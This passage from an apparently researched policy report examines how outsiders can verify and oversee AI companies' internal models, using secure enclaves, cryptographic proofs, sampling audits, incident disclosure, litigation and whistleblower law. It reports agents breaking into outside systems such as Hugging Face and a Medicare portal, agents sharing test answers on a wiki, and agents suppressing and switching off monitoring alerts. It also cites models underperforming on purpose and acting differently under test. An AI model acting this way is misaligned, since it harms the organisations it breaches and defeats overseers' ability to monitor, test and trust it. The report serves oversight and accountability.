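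The drawback is how much computing the company must do to produce a proof. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (April 2026) still called this "computationally prohibitive" for models with tens of billions of weights. Proofs about training are further behind, since training repeats a similar calculation an enormous number of times. A survey, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (June 2026), says researchers are beginning to build prototypes.

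*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits in which the parties won't trust any hardware, and enclaves when they will trust it. Only enclaves are practical for frontier models so far. Zero-knowledge proofs are currently best used for small calculations about a large model, such as showing that a list of numbers the company has committed to adds up to the total in its report.

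### Secure multiparty computation

Secure multiparty computation lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing one another their inputs. Suppose companies A, B and C want to publish the total number of times their internal models got around a restriction last month, but none wants to reveal its own number. Each company splits its number into three random-looking pieces that add up to it, with sums wrapping around to 0 after 99. It keeps one piece and sends one to each of the other two companies.

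| Company | Secret number | Piece for A | Piece for B | Piece for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 61 | 83 | 68 |
| B | 5 | 20 | 47 | 38 |
| C | 30 | 9 | 75 | 46 |

A's pieces add up to 212, which is 12 on this clock. Each company then adds up the column of pieces it holds and announces the result. A announces 90, B announces 5 (from 205) and C announces 52 (from 152). These add up to 147, or 47 on the clock, which is the true total. No company has seen more than one piece of another's number, and that piece could belong to any number.

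The method guarantees that the numbers are added correctly but not that they are true, since A could enter 2 instead of 12. The parties also have to trust each other not to collude. If B and C share their numbers, they can subtract them from 47 to get A's. Encryption can't prevent this failure of output privacy, because the published total reveals A's number to anyone who knows the other two.

The parties can also multiply secret numbers, but they must exchange messages to do so. A language model does billions of multiplications to produce each token, so the messages would soon overwhelm the connection. Trask and colleagues compare multiparty computation with homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate directly on encrypted data but needs far more computing and less traffic. Multiparty computation suits small joint sums, such as a count of incidents, while enclaves are more practical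 for testing a whole model.

### How large a model anyone has tested

Some trials of tools like these have involved social media companies. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes a 2023 trial in which researchers analyzed data from the French platform Dailymotion without seeing it. The data recorded which videos the platform had shown its users. The researchers used software from OpenMined, a nonprofit that has also been involved in the main trials on AI models.

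In 2024 OpenMined ran a trial with Anthropic staff and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), a government body that tests AI models. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial, in which neither side risked a real secret. GPT-2, which OpenAI published in 2019, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows from a public set of biology questions stood in for the institute's. Each side also supplied a fake version of its model or questions, so that a researcher could write the test without seeing GPT-2 or the five rows. Both sides then read and signed the code, an NVIDIA enclave in Microsoft's cloud ran it, and only the researcher received the results.

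The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everybody on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. The other 96% of the time was spent agreeing on what the enclave should run. Participants also found the technical detail hard to follow, and wanted something as simple as the padlock in a web browser. Agreement would take far longer than half an hour with a real dangerous-capability test and two legal departments. The researcher could also see the model's architecture, which was harmless with GPT-2 but wouldn't be with an unreleased model.

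The prototype in *Attestable Audits* tested a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. The enclave ran on ordinary processors, so Schnabl and colleagues had to compress the model to fit. They gave it 500 prompts on each of three tests, for general knowledge, summarising and toxic answers. On the knowledge test it scored 51.4%, against 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a GPU. The enclave can sign a statement that the compressed model came from the original, but this doesn't make them equally capable, so a test for dangerous skills could miss one that compression had weakened.

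Running the model in the enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the 12 cents it cost on the GPU. The paper's headline figure is 21.7 times, but by its own prices that is the cost of an ordinary processor without an enclave relative to the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expected GPU enclaves to reduce the cost penalty to about five times. OpenMined's team puts the slowdown on such chips below 5%.

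Neither trial used a secret model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced that Google DeepMind had run a trial with real secrets on both sides. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent AI audits, tested it with unreleased prompts from MLCommons, an industry group that runs benchmarks, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts. The evaluators couldn't see the weights, and Google couldn't see the prompts or the model's answers. MLCommons has good reason to want its prompts hidden. Its safety test has more than 24,000 prompts in each language, and it keeps about half of them private for the official test (MLCommons, *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*).

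The announcements report no scores, so their main evidence is that two organisations with something to lose agreed to the arrangement. The model was also an easy choice for Google, because Flash-Lite is the low-cost line among the Gemini models it runs in its data centres, and customers had been able to use this one for about a year.

An unreleased frontier model would be much harder to test this way. Companies don't publish the size of their best models, but some openly available ones have about a trillion weights, 125 times as many as the Llama model. At one byte per weight, that is 1,000 gigabytes. NVIDIA's H100, the chip in OpenMined's first trial, holds 80 gigabytes, so the model would need at least 13 of them. Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that GPU enclaves couldn't span several chips. NVIDIA designed its later Blackwell chips to encrypt the links between them, which should remove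 this obstacle, but OpenMined's team warned that the timing of messages between chips in a large cluster could leak information about the model. NIST, the US government's standards agency, is also working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides, and plans to use the results for voluntary standards.

### A sealed test of Heron

Suppose an evaluator has 500 secret questions about breaking into computer networks, and Heron's makers want to keep its weights secret. With an enclave, the test could work like this:

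1. The company gives the evaluator a hash of Heron's weights, and the evaluator gives the company a hash of the questions and correct answers. Neither can now swap its file unnoticed.
2. The two agree on a short program that runs the questions, marks the answers and releases one number. Both read it, sign it and keep its hash.
3. The enclave starts with that program. Its chip signs an attestation with the program's hash and a new public key.
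4. Each side checks the signature and the hash separately.
5. The company encrypts the weights with the public key, the evaluator encrypts the questions, and both send their files to the enclave.
6. The program decrypts the files, checks them against the hashes from the first step, and stops if either differs.
7. The program runs the test and releases the score. The chip signs a statement that ties the score to the hashes of the model, the questions and the program.
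8. The enclave wipes its memory and shuts down. Both sides keep the signed statement, and can publish it in a log that nobody can quietly edit.

Checking the test code is the most important step, because a dishonest evaluator could write a program that outputs part of the weights disguised as a score, and a dishonest company could write one that copies out the test questions. Both sides can spot this in a short program, but a long one is harder to check. Schnabl and colleagues' system therefore runs the test code in an additional sealed compartment that can return only one combined result.

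Hiding a model's answers from evaluators makes mistakes in the scoring harder to find. In *Attestable Audits*, a compressed model's score rose from 51.4% to 57.4% when Schnabl and colleagues excluded answers that their scoring software couldn't read. An evaluator who saw only the first number would underrate the model. Also releasing the number of unreadable answers would fix this problem but reveal slightly more about the model.

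### How much a score gives away

Information theory uses bits to measure how much a test result reveals. One bit settles a question with two equally likely answers, and a result with N possible values reveals at most log2(N) bits. A pass or fail therefore reveals at most 1 bit. A score from 0.00 to 100.00 has 10,001 possible values and reveals at most 13.3 bits. With 500 questions and no partial marks, only 501 scores are possible, so the limit is 9 bits. The average is lower when the outcome is predictable. If everybody is 99% sure that Heron will pass, the result reveals only 0.08 bits on average.

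A trillion weights at one byte each come to 8 trillion bits, so smuggling them out through test scores that carry 13.3 bits each would take about 600 billion tests. Much more would leak if the evaluator could read the model's answers. Five hundred answers of 300 words each come to about 7 million bits of plain text, which a thief could use to help train an imitation of the model.

Bits measure the amount of information, not its value. Twenty yes-or-no answers reveal at most 20 bits, but that is enough to single out one item from a list of a million. If the evaluator may ask anything, the answer to "Did the company train Heron with this method?" reveals at most one bit but may be very valuable to a rival. The company and the evaluator therefore need to agree on the kind of question as well as the number of tests. They should also hide how long the test takes, because the model's speed can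 indicate its size.

Limiting how many bits an evaluator receives doesn't help when somebody objects to the evaluator learning the result. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports a September letter in which the UK's institute wrote that Anthropic was keeping Mythos 5.1 from everyone outside the US. The White House had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from British testers until it had reviewed them. In October the minister said that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. An enclave might have reassured US officials if they were worried about theft. But if they wanted to be the first to know what the models could do, they would have objected to sharing the score itself, and only the two governments could settle that.

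### Models the company has not declared

Every signature in Heron's test covers a single file of weights, identified by its hash. The proofs remain valid even if the company has a stronger model that it hasn't disclosed. The problem is worse with internal models because they change often. Another day of training gives Heron a new hash, so yesterday's score strictly applies to a model that nobody uses any more. Staff can also give a model new tools and permissions without changing its hash.

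An overseer can also check which models did the company's work. Suppose the company lists every job that its computers ran last month, and an evaluator picks 100 at random and finds that all of them used declared models. If a share *p* of all jobs used undeclared models, the chance that the sample would include none of them is (1 − *p*)^100, which falls to 5% when *p* is 2.95%. The evaluator can therefore be 95% confident that the undeclared share is below about 3%. A larger sample with the same result would lower that limit.

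| Random jobs checked, all on declared models | Undeclared share at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | Below 3.0% |
| 300 | Below 1.0% |
| 1,000 | Below 0.3% |
| 3,000 | Below 0.1% |

But a training run on thousands of chips might be a single job among millions, so a sample of jobs would almost certainly miss it. The evaluator should therefore sample chip-hours, so that a run's chance of being picked depends on how much computing it used. Even then, a 3% limit can leave room for a large run. If the company has a million chips, 3% is 30,000. If each chip does a third of 10^15 calculations a second, as in the earlier example of California's size threshold, 30,000 chips would pass that threshold of 10^26 calculations in about 116 days. With 1,000 clean samples, the limit falls to 3,000 chips, which would need more than three years.

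The calculation works only if the list is complete. The company should hand over a hash of the list before the evaluator chooses entries to check, so that it can't remove an awkward one afterwards. The evaluator can also compare the list with the number of chips the company owns. A company with 100,000 chips has 2.4 million chip-hours a day. If its list accounts for 2.2 million, it has to explain the other 200,000, and repairs and idle time may or may not account for them all. Chips that it rents under another name won't appear in either figure.

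To check a single entry, an overseer still has to rely on the company's own log of which model ran. Hardware attestation could replace the log if each chip signed the hash of the weights it used. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a similar system for training, in which chips occasionally save a copy of the weights so that inspectors can check what a company has trained. Schnabl and colleagues' method of tying a compressed model to its original could also link each day's version of Heron to the one before, so that updates didn't look like undeclared models. These methods exist separately, but an AI company would have to install them across its data centres before an overseer could rely on them.

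Sampling finds large amounts of undeclared work but easily misses small amounts. Running a finished model for a few dozen researchers takes few chips, so this use could stay under any of the limits in the table.

### Where calculation stops helping

A signed score shows how a model behaved in the test, but the model may behave differently in use. Schnabl and colleagues cite research in which language models deliberately underperformed. Secret questions help because the company can't train the model on them, and the evaluator can make them look like ordinary jobs. But an enclave starts with an empty memory and a fixed program, while an internal agent may work for days with access to code, files and other agents. A model that can detect this difference can change its behavior during the test. The company could also commit to a version that refuses dangerous requests while letting staff use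 one that doesn't, so the evaluator has to ask for both.

Outsiders can answer some questions about a model from its training records without seeing the records themselves, at least on a small scale. EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, used OpenMined's software to let outside evaluators study a private set of training data without revealing it. This works for questions that somebody can write as a program, such as how often a certain kind of document occurs. It is much less useful to an evaluator who doesn't yet know what to look for. METR's understanding of what limits Anthropic's progress changed several times during its visit, and with this method each change would have meant negotiating a new program with the company.

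Other facts aren't in any file. Heron's head of safety opposed giving it access to the training computers, but no test of the weights would reveal this, and the job list would show only that the access began. An outsider can learn of her objection only if someone asks her or she decides to speak.

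## What came out through employees, victims and courts

Much of what the public learned about internal models in 2026 came from disclosures the companies had not planned. Hugging Face noticed a break-in to its systems, outside researchers uncovered a strange episode on a German wiki, three dismissed employees published a letter, and California sued. These disclosures are also evidence about planned oversight. If boards, confidential reports and evaluators worked well, accidents and disputes would seldom reveal anything important that overseers didn't already know.

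### Who spoke first

In at least five cases during 2026, models in training or testing got into outside computer systems or misused them.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | Who disclosed it first | When outsiders heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German wiki (OpenAI) | 24 May to 22 June | Weeks before the public did | Outside researchers | Public: 4 September |
| Australian Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI) | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | By 12 August | OpenAI, by email | Government: 10 September. Public: 24 September |
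| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11 to 13 July, after a start on 8 July | 20 July | Hugging Face, without naming OpenAI | Public: 16 July. OpenAI named itself on 21 July |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | By 30 July | Anthropic | Public: 30 July |
| Three companies (Google) | May | Unclear | Unclear, though Google acknowledged it | Public: by late September |

The Anthropic dates come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The only source for Google is a short passage in a Russian news report, The Insider's *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал портал австралийской системы здравоохранения Medicare*. According to the passage, Google was at least the fourth large developer to acknowledge such a breach in 2026, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

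The attack on Hugging Face led to the discovery of other incidents. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI traced the activity behind the attack back to May, but connected its agents to it only after Hugging Face had published a blog post. OpenAI then reviewed billions of earlier training and testing runs and found the Medicare breach, which the Australian government had not noticed. There are probably other incidents that neither the company nor the victim has found. By the start of October, OpenAI said it had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents tied to its systems, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026), though a notice doesn't always mean that an agent reached anything confidential.

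OpenAI's agents wrote roughly 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers, using it to share answers to their tests. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that a moderator noticed the posts in June and began deleting them. On 21 June someone on OpenAI's network started to browse the site, and the posting stopped the next day. Researchers led by Nightingale, the group whose founder later criticised OpenAI's terms for evaluators, rebuilt the deleted pages and published them 75 days after that first visit. CTech cites a Reuters report that company officials had learned of the incident weeks before it became public, though the visit alone doesn't show what OpenAI's managers knew.

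OpenAI explained that it had treated misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers didn't intend, as a research question to write up in documents such as system cards. It had treated the Hugging Face attack as a security incident and disclosed it within a day. The distinction is understandable, since the wiki held no secrets and the industry had no standard for reporting such behaviour. But it meant that how OpenAI classified an event internally also determined whether anyone outside heard about it. OpenAI promised a disclosure framework the day after Nightingale's report and published one 11 days later.

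### Eighty-three days in Australia

The Medicare case is the best documented because Senator Fatima Payman asked for the correspondence, and the Australian government tabled almost 100 pages of it in parliament on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from those pages.

The agent ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products, according to the company's statement in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI had given the agent a question about public spending on medicines. The agent got into the portal early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, and the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at 2.42am on 10 September.

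OpenAI emailed the agency 83 days after its agent got into the Medicare portal. The usual figure of 84 counts from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email. For up to 54 of the 83 days nobody seems to have known about the breach, and for the other 29 OpenAI knew but the agency didn't. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that the company said it had wanted to send a detailed account once its investigation was complete and should have shared preliminary findings sooner. But its email was five paragraphs long and went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public.

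The email also told the agency that the review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys, but OpenAI's statement in late September listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more in between, but for the first weeks the people securing the portal had the wrong information on this important point. Both the email and the statement said that the model had not reached patients' records.

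Australia's government was slow too. Staff checked the inbox once a day and read the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. The prime minister's office, the cybersecurity coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute didn't hear about it for nine days, and according to Bot Mutiny the agency first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach, he complained about OpenAI's delay but also said the investigation would examine why government systems hadn't detected it (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)).

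A legal deadline like California's 15 days would have roughly halved the time OpenAI knew about the breach without disclosing it. It would not have shortened the 54 days before anyone noticed the breach, and it would have done little about a report that went to the wrong inbox. To catch breaches sooner, companies need to monitor their agents while they work, and to make sure reports reach the right people, governments need to name an office to receive them. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the activity and alerted staff at once.

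### California v. OpenAI

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims. In the first, under the state's Unfair Competition Law, Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled people about how safely it develops and tests models, and let agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. In the second, he alleges that its conduct is a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms a whole community.

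The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict controls and constant oversight while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator access to critical systems. Bonta blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, and his office calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). No court has ruled on these allegations.

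Much of the state's information came from OpenAI. The company told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents," which may make the other incidents sound worse than they were, because a loss of control isn't necessarily a cyberattack. The complaint also relies on OpenAI's publications. In October the company had reported that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

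The state says it got much less when it demanded documents. Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and had served a subpoena by the start of October. His office also invited anyone with information to come forward (California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026)). According to the complaint, OpenAI produced "just a smattering" of material that was already public, along with self-serving blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders (The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), which takes the quotation from the news site CyberScoop). If the description is fair, OpenAI was withholding details of security incidents from the state's chief law enforcement officer while he was investigating them.

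OpenAI denies stonewalling. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said it had briefed the office several times, published technical and independent reports, and identified no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. The state disagrees and points to the Medicare breach (Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). Pusateri added that the suit appears to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta support that point, but they don't rebut the charge that OpenAI's own assurances were misleading.

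The suit could also discourage the openness that helped to produce it. A company that sees its candid reports quoted in a complaint will be tempted to publish less. A duty to report would reduce that temptation, since a company couldn't avoid legal trouble by saying nothing and its competitors would have to disclose the same things.

The fines are unlikely to do the defendants much financial harm. California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted the 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 in total. California courts have sometimes counted a violation for each person misled, which could produce a far larger sum. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

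Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the suit could lead a judge to order better monitoring, or could produce a fuller account of what happened through discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents. No evaluator's contract gives anyone comparable power to obtain documents. Trade secrecy is only a partial defence against disclosure in court. California lets the owner of a trade secret withhold it unless doing so would tend to conceal fraud or otherwise cause injustice, and judges can let the other side read sensitive material on condition that it stays confidential.

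Courts are slow, however, and a settlement can end discovery before the public sees anything. Sutskever testified about Altman's 2023 dismissal almost two years later. At that pace, the public would read sworn testimony about the Hugging Face attack in 2028, long after newer models had replaced the ones involved. Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the attack, and the Federal Trade Commission has opened an industry-wide investigation that could take years.

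Discovery can also expose the people who talk. In 2025, during its lawsuit with Musk, OpenAI sent subpoenas to several of its critics. Calvin, the policy advocate, says a sheriff's deputy came to his home with a demand for his communications with lawmakers, students and former OpenAI employees about SB 53. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that the head of another nonprofit, the Midas Project, received a similar demand that also covered communications with journalists. Jason Kwon of OpenAI replied that Calvin's group, Encode, had sided with Musk in the case, and that the company was looking for conflicts of interest and ties to competitors. That was a legitimate question for the lawsuit, but it didn't require all of those messages. Calvin says in Cybernews' *OpenAI hounds AI safety advocate over alleged link to Elon Musk* (2025) that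 Encode objected and OpenAI never replied. The demand could still discourage employees from contacting advocacy groups.

### What employees may say, and to whom

Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, publicly criticised those subpoenas and recalled an earlier crisis over confidentiality agreements. In May 2024 Vox had reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company or mention the promise itself. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused when he left that year and expected to lose equity worth about 85% of his family's wealth.

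Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the threat. Vox then published company documents, bearing his signature, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the promises. The ban on mentioning the agreement may have done the most damage, because outsiders who don't know that former staff have signed one can easily mistake their silence for contentment.

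In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, mostly OpenAI, published the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, six of them anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, while many risks from AI involve no lawbreaking. They asked companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to set up an anonymous way for staff to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to let staff speak publicly as long as they protect trade secrets.

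Their most contentious request was that companies not retaliate against anyone who publishes confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. A company can object that the employee alone decides when a process has failed, and may misjudge which information a thief could use. This objection is much weaker if employees can report anonymously to a competent outsider, because then hardly anyone needs to publish.

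SB 53 forbids AI developers to punish certain employees for reporting to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company who has authority over them or the power to fix the problem. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and update their directors on it every quarter.

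The protection covers only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The table shows how it applies to Heron, the hypothetical unreleased model.

| Who speaks | What she reports | To whom | Does SB 53 protect her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron's head of safety | Heron could help kill hundreds of people, and the chief executive overruled her | Attorney general | Yes, if her belief is reasonable |
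| The same person | The same | A newspaper or an outside evaluator | No |
| An engineer who trains Heron and has no safety duties | The same | Attorney general | No, though California's general whistleblower law applies if she suspects lawbreaking |
| A contractor who tests Heron | The same | Attorney general | Probably not, because the section covers employees |
| Heron's head of safety | Heron is far ahead of any model on sale, with no particular danger | Attorney general | No |

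The exclusion of engineers is the hardest to defend. The people who train a model often see a problem before the safety team does, and the attorney general could keep their reports as confidential as anyone else's.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further. It would protect contractors as well as employees, and workers could not sign these rights away. It would cover reports of security weaknesses that could let somebody steal an AI system, and reports that a company had failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger to the public. Congress hasn't passed it, and it lapses when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so its supporters will probably have to reintroduce it.

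### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 8 October 2026, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three safety researchers OpenAI had just dismissed, published a letter to the company's safety bodies. OpenAI had confirmed the dismissals a week earlier, saying the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The Wall Street Journal first reported the story, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

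Korbak, METR's contact during the Hugging Face inquiry, says a manager told him OpenAI was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, and that he received no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to suggest that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. The letter says he carefully removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026) reports that all three deny being the source of an article in The Information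 about security concerns over OpenAI's latest model.

OpenAI answered on 9 October that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It said the firings had nothing to do with raising concerns and that it had never fired anyone for doing so. It also said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, which it announced the following month. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes OpenAI's reply at length.

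Both accounts could be largely true. The researchers may have shared something without the required approval while doing what they thought their jobs demanded. Safety staff who work with outside evaluators share sensitive material with them, so they have more chances than most staff to break such a rule. A company has to be able to dismiss people who ignore the rule, and it has fair reasons not to discuss individual cases. But a rule that staff often have to interpret in a hurry also gives a hostile manager an easy excuse to dismiss someone. OpenAI gave the same kind of reason in 2024 for dismissing Aschenbrenner, who had taken security concerns to directors. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and neither the three researchers nor the public has seen the evidence OpenAI relied on.

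SB 53 would only partly protect the researchers. Complaints to a manager about catastrophic danger can qualify for protection, but conversations with METR don't, because the law's list of recipients doesn't include outside evaluators. If one of the researchers sued and showed that a protected complaint had contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway. A judge could then examine OpenAI's investigation, which nobody outside the company can currently read.

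Wang thinks the remaining staff learned that they could be dismissed next if they raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups. Some still spoke out after the dismissals. In November, insiders told Axios, mostly anonymously, about far more powerful unreleased models. SB 53 doesn't protect this route, and outsiders find it the hardest to check. If the dismissals made staff more wary of evaluators and managers than of journalists, OpenAI may have made a damaging leak more likely.

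### Fewer people who know

Keeping sensitive research to a small team reduces leaks, but it also reduces the number of people who could report a danger. To use invented figures, suppose each person who knows a secret has a 0.1% chance of leaking it to a thief or rival in a year, as in the earlier example. If the secret is a serious danger, suppose each also has a 2% chance of reporting it to an overseer.

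| Who knows | Chance of a leak | Chance that somebody reports the danger |
|---|---|---|
| 500 staff | 39.4% | Over 99.9% |
| 50 staff | 4.9% | 63.6% |
| 5 staff | 0.5% | 9.6% |
| 5 staff and one overseer who reports 90% of dangers | 0.6% | 91.0% |

Cutting a team from 50 people to five removes most of the risk of a leak, but also most of the chance that anyone speaks up. Adding one person whose job is to report problems restores that chance and hardly changes the risk of a leak. A company can therefore keep its teams small if each includes someone who answers to the board or an outside body.

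Real groups are probably worse at reporting than this calculation suggests. Managers pick people they trust for the most secret projects, and close colleagues influence one another, so their decisions about whether to report aren't independent. Compartments also divide the facts among employees. One engineer may know that a model can edit its own training code, and another that the monitor for that code is broken, but neither knows enough to be alarmed. And when agents take over work that used to need 50 people, the company loses 50 possible witnesses, even if it never decided to hide anything.

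### Progress that hurts nobody

Victims, employees and courts reveal harm and dissent fairly well, though late. An intrusion leaves traces on somebody else's computers, and a harmed party can complain, publish or sue. People involved in a dispute have a grievance and something to say. Harm can also reveal what models are able to do. Before July, the public had little idea that hundreds of OpenAI's agents could work together on an attack for days. But an incident shows only what a model happened to do, which may be far less than it can do.

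A capability gain that hurts nobody leaves little evidence of this kind. If Heron doubled the speed of its makers' research, no outside organisation would find anything odd in its own logs. California would have no victim to point to, and a suit over misleading statements would be possible only if the company had made such statements. Employees might well be proud of the result and not want to expose it.

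Leaks sometimes disclose progress, as those about Q* in 2023 and the Axios report did, but neither showed how large the advance was. METR could estimate Anthropic's speed-up only because the company had agreed to show it internal test scores. An employee could have sent those scores to the attorney general, but SB 53 would have protected her only if she worked on safety and could argue that the speed-up itself was a catastrophic danger or that the company had violated that law.
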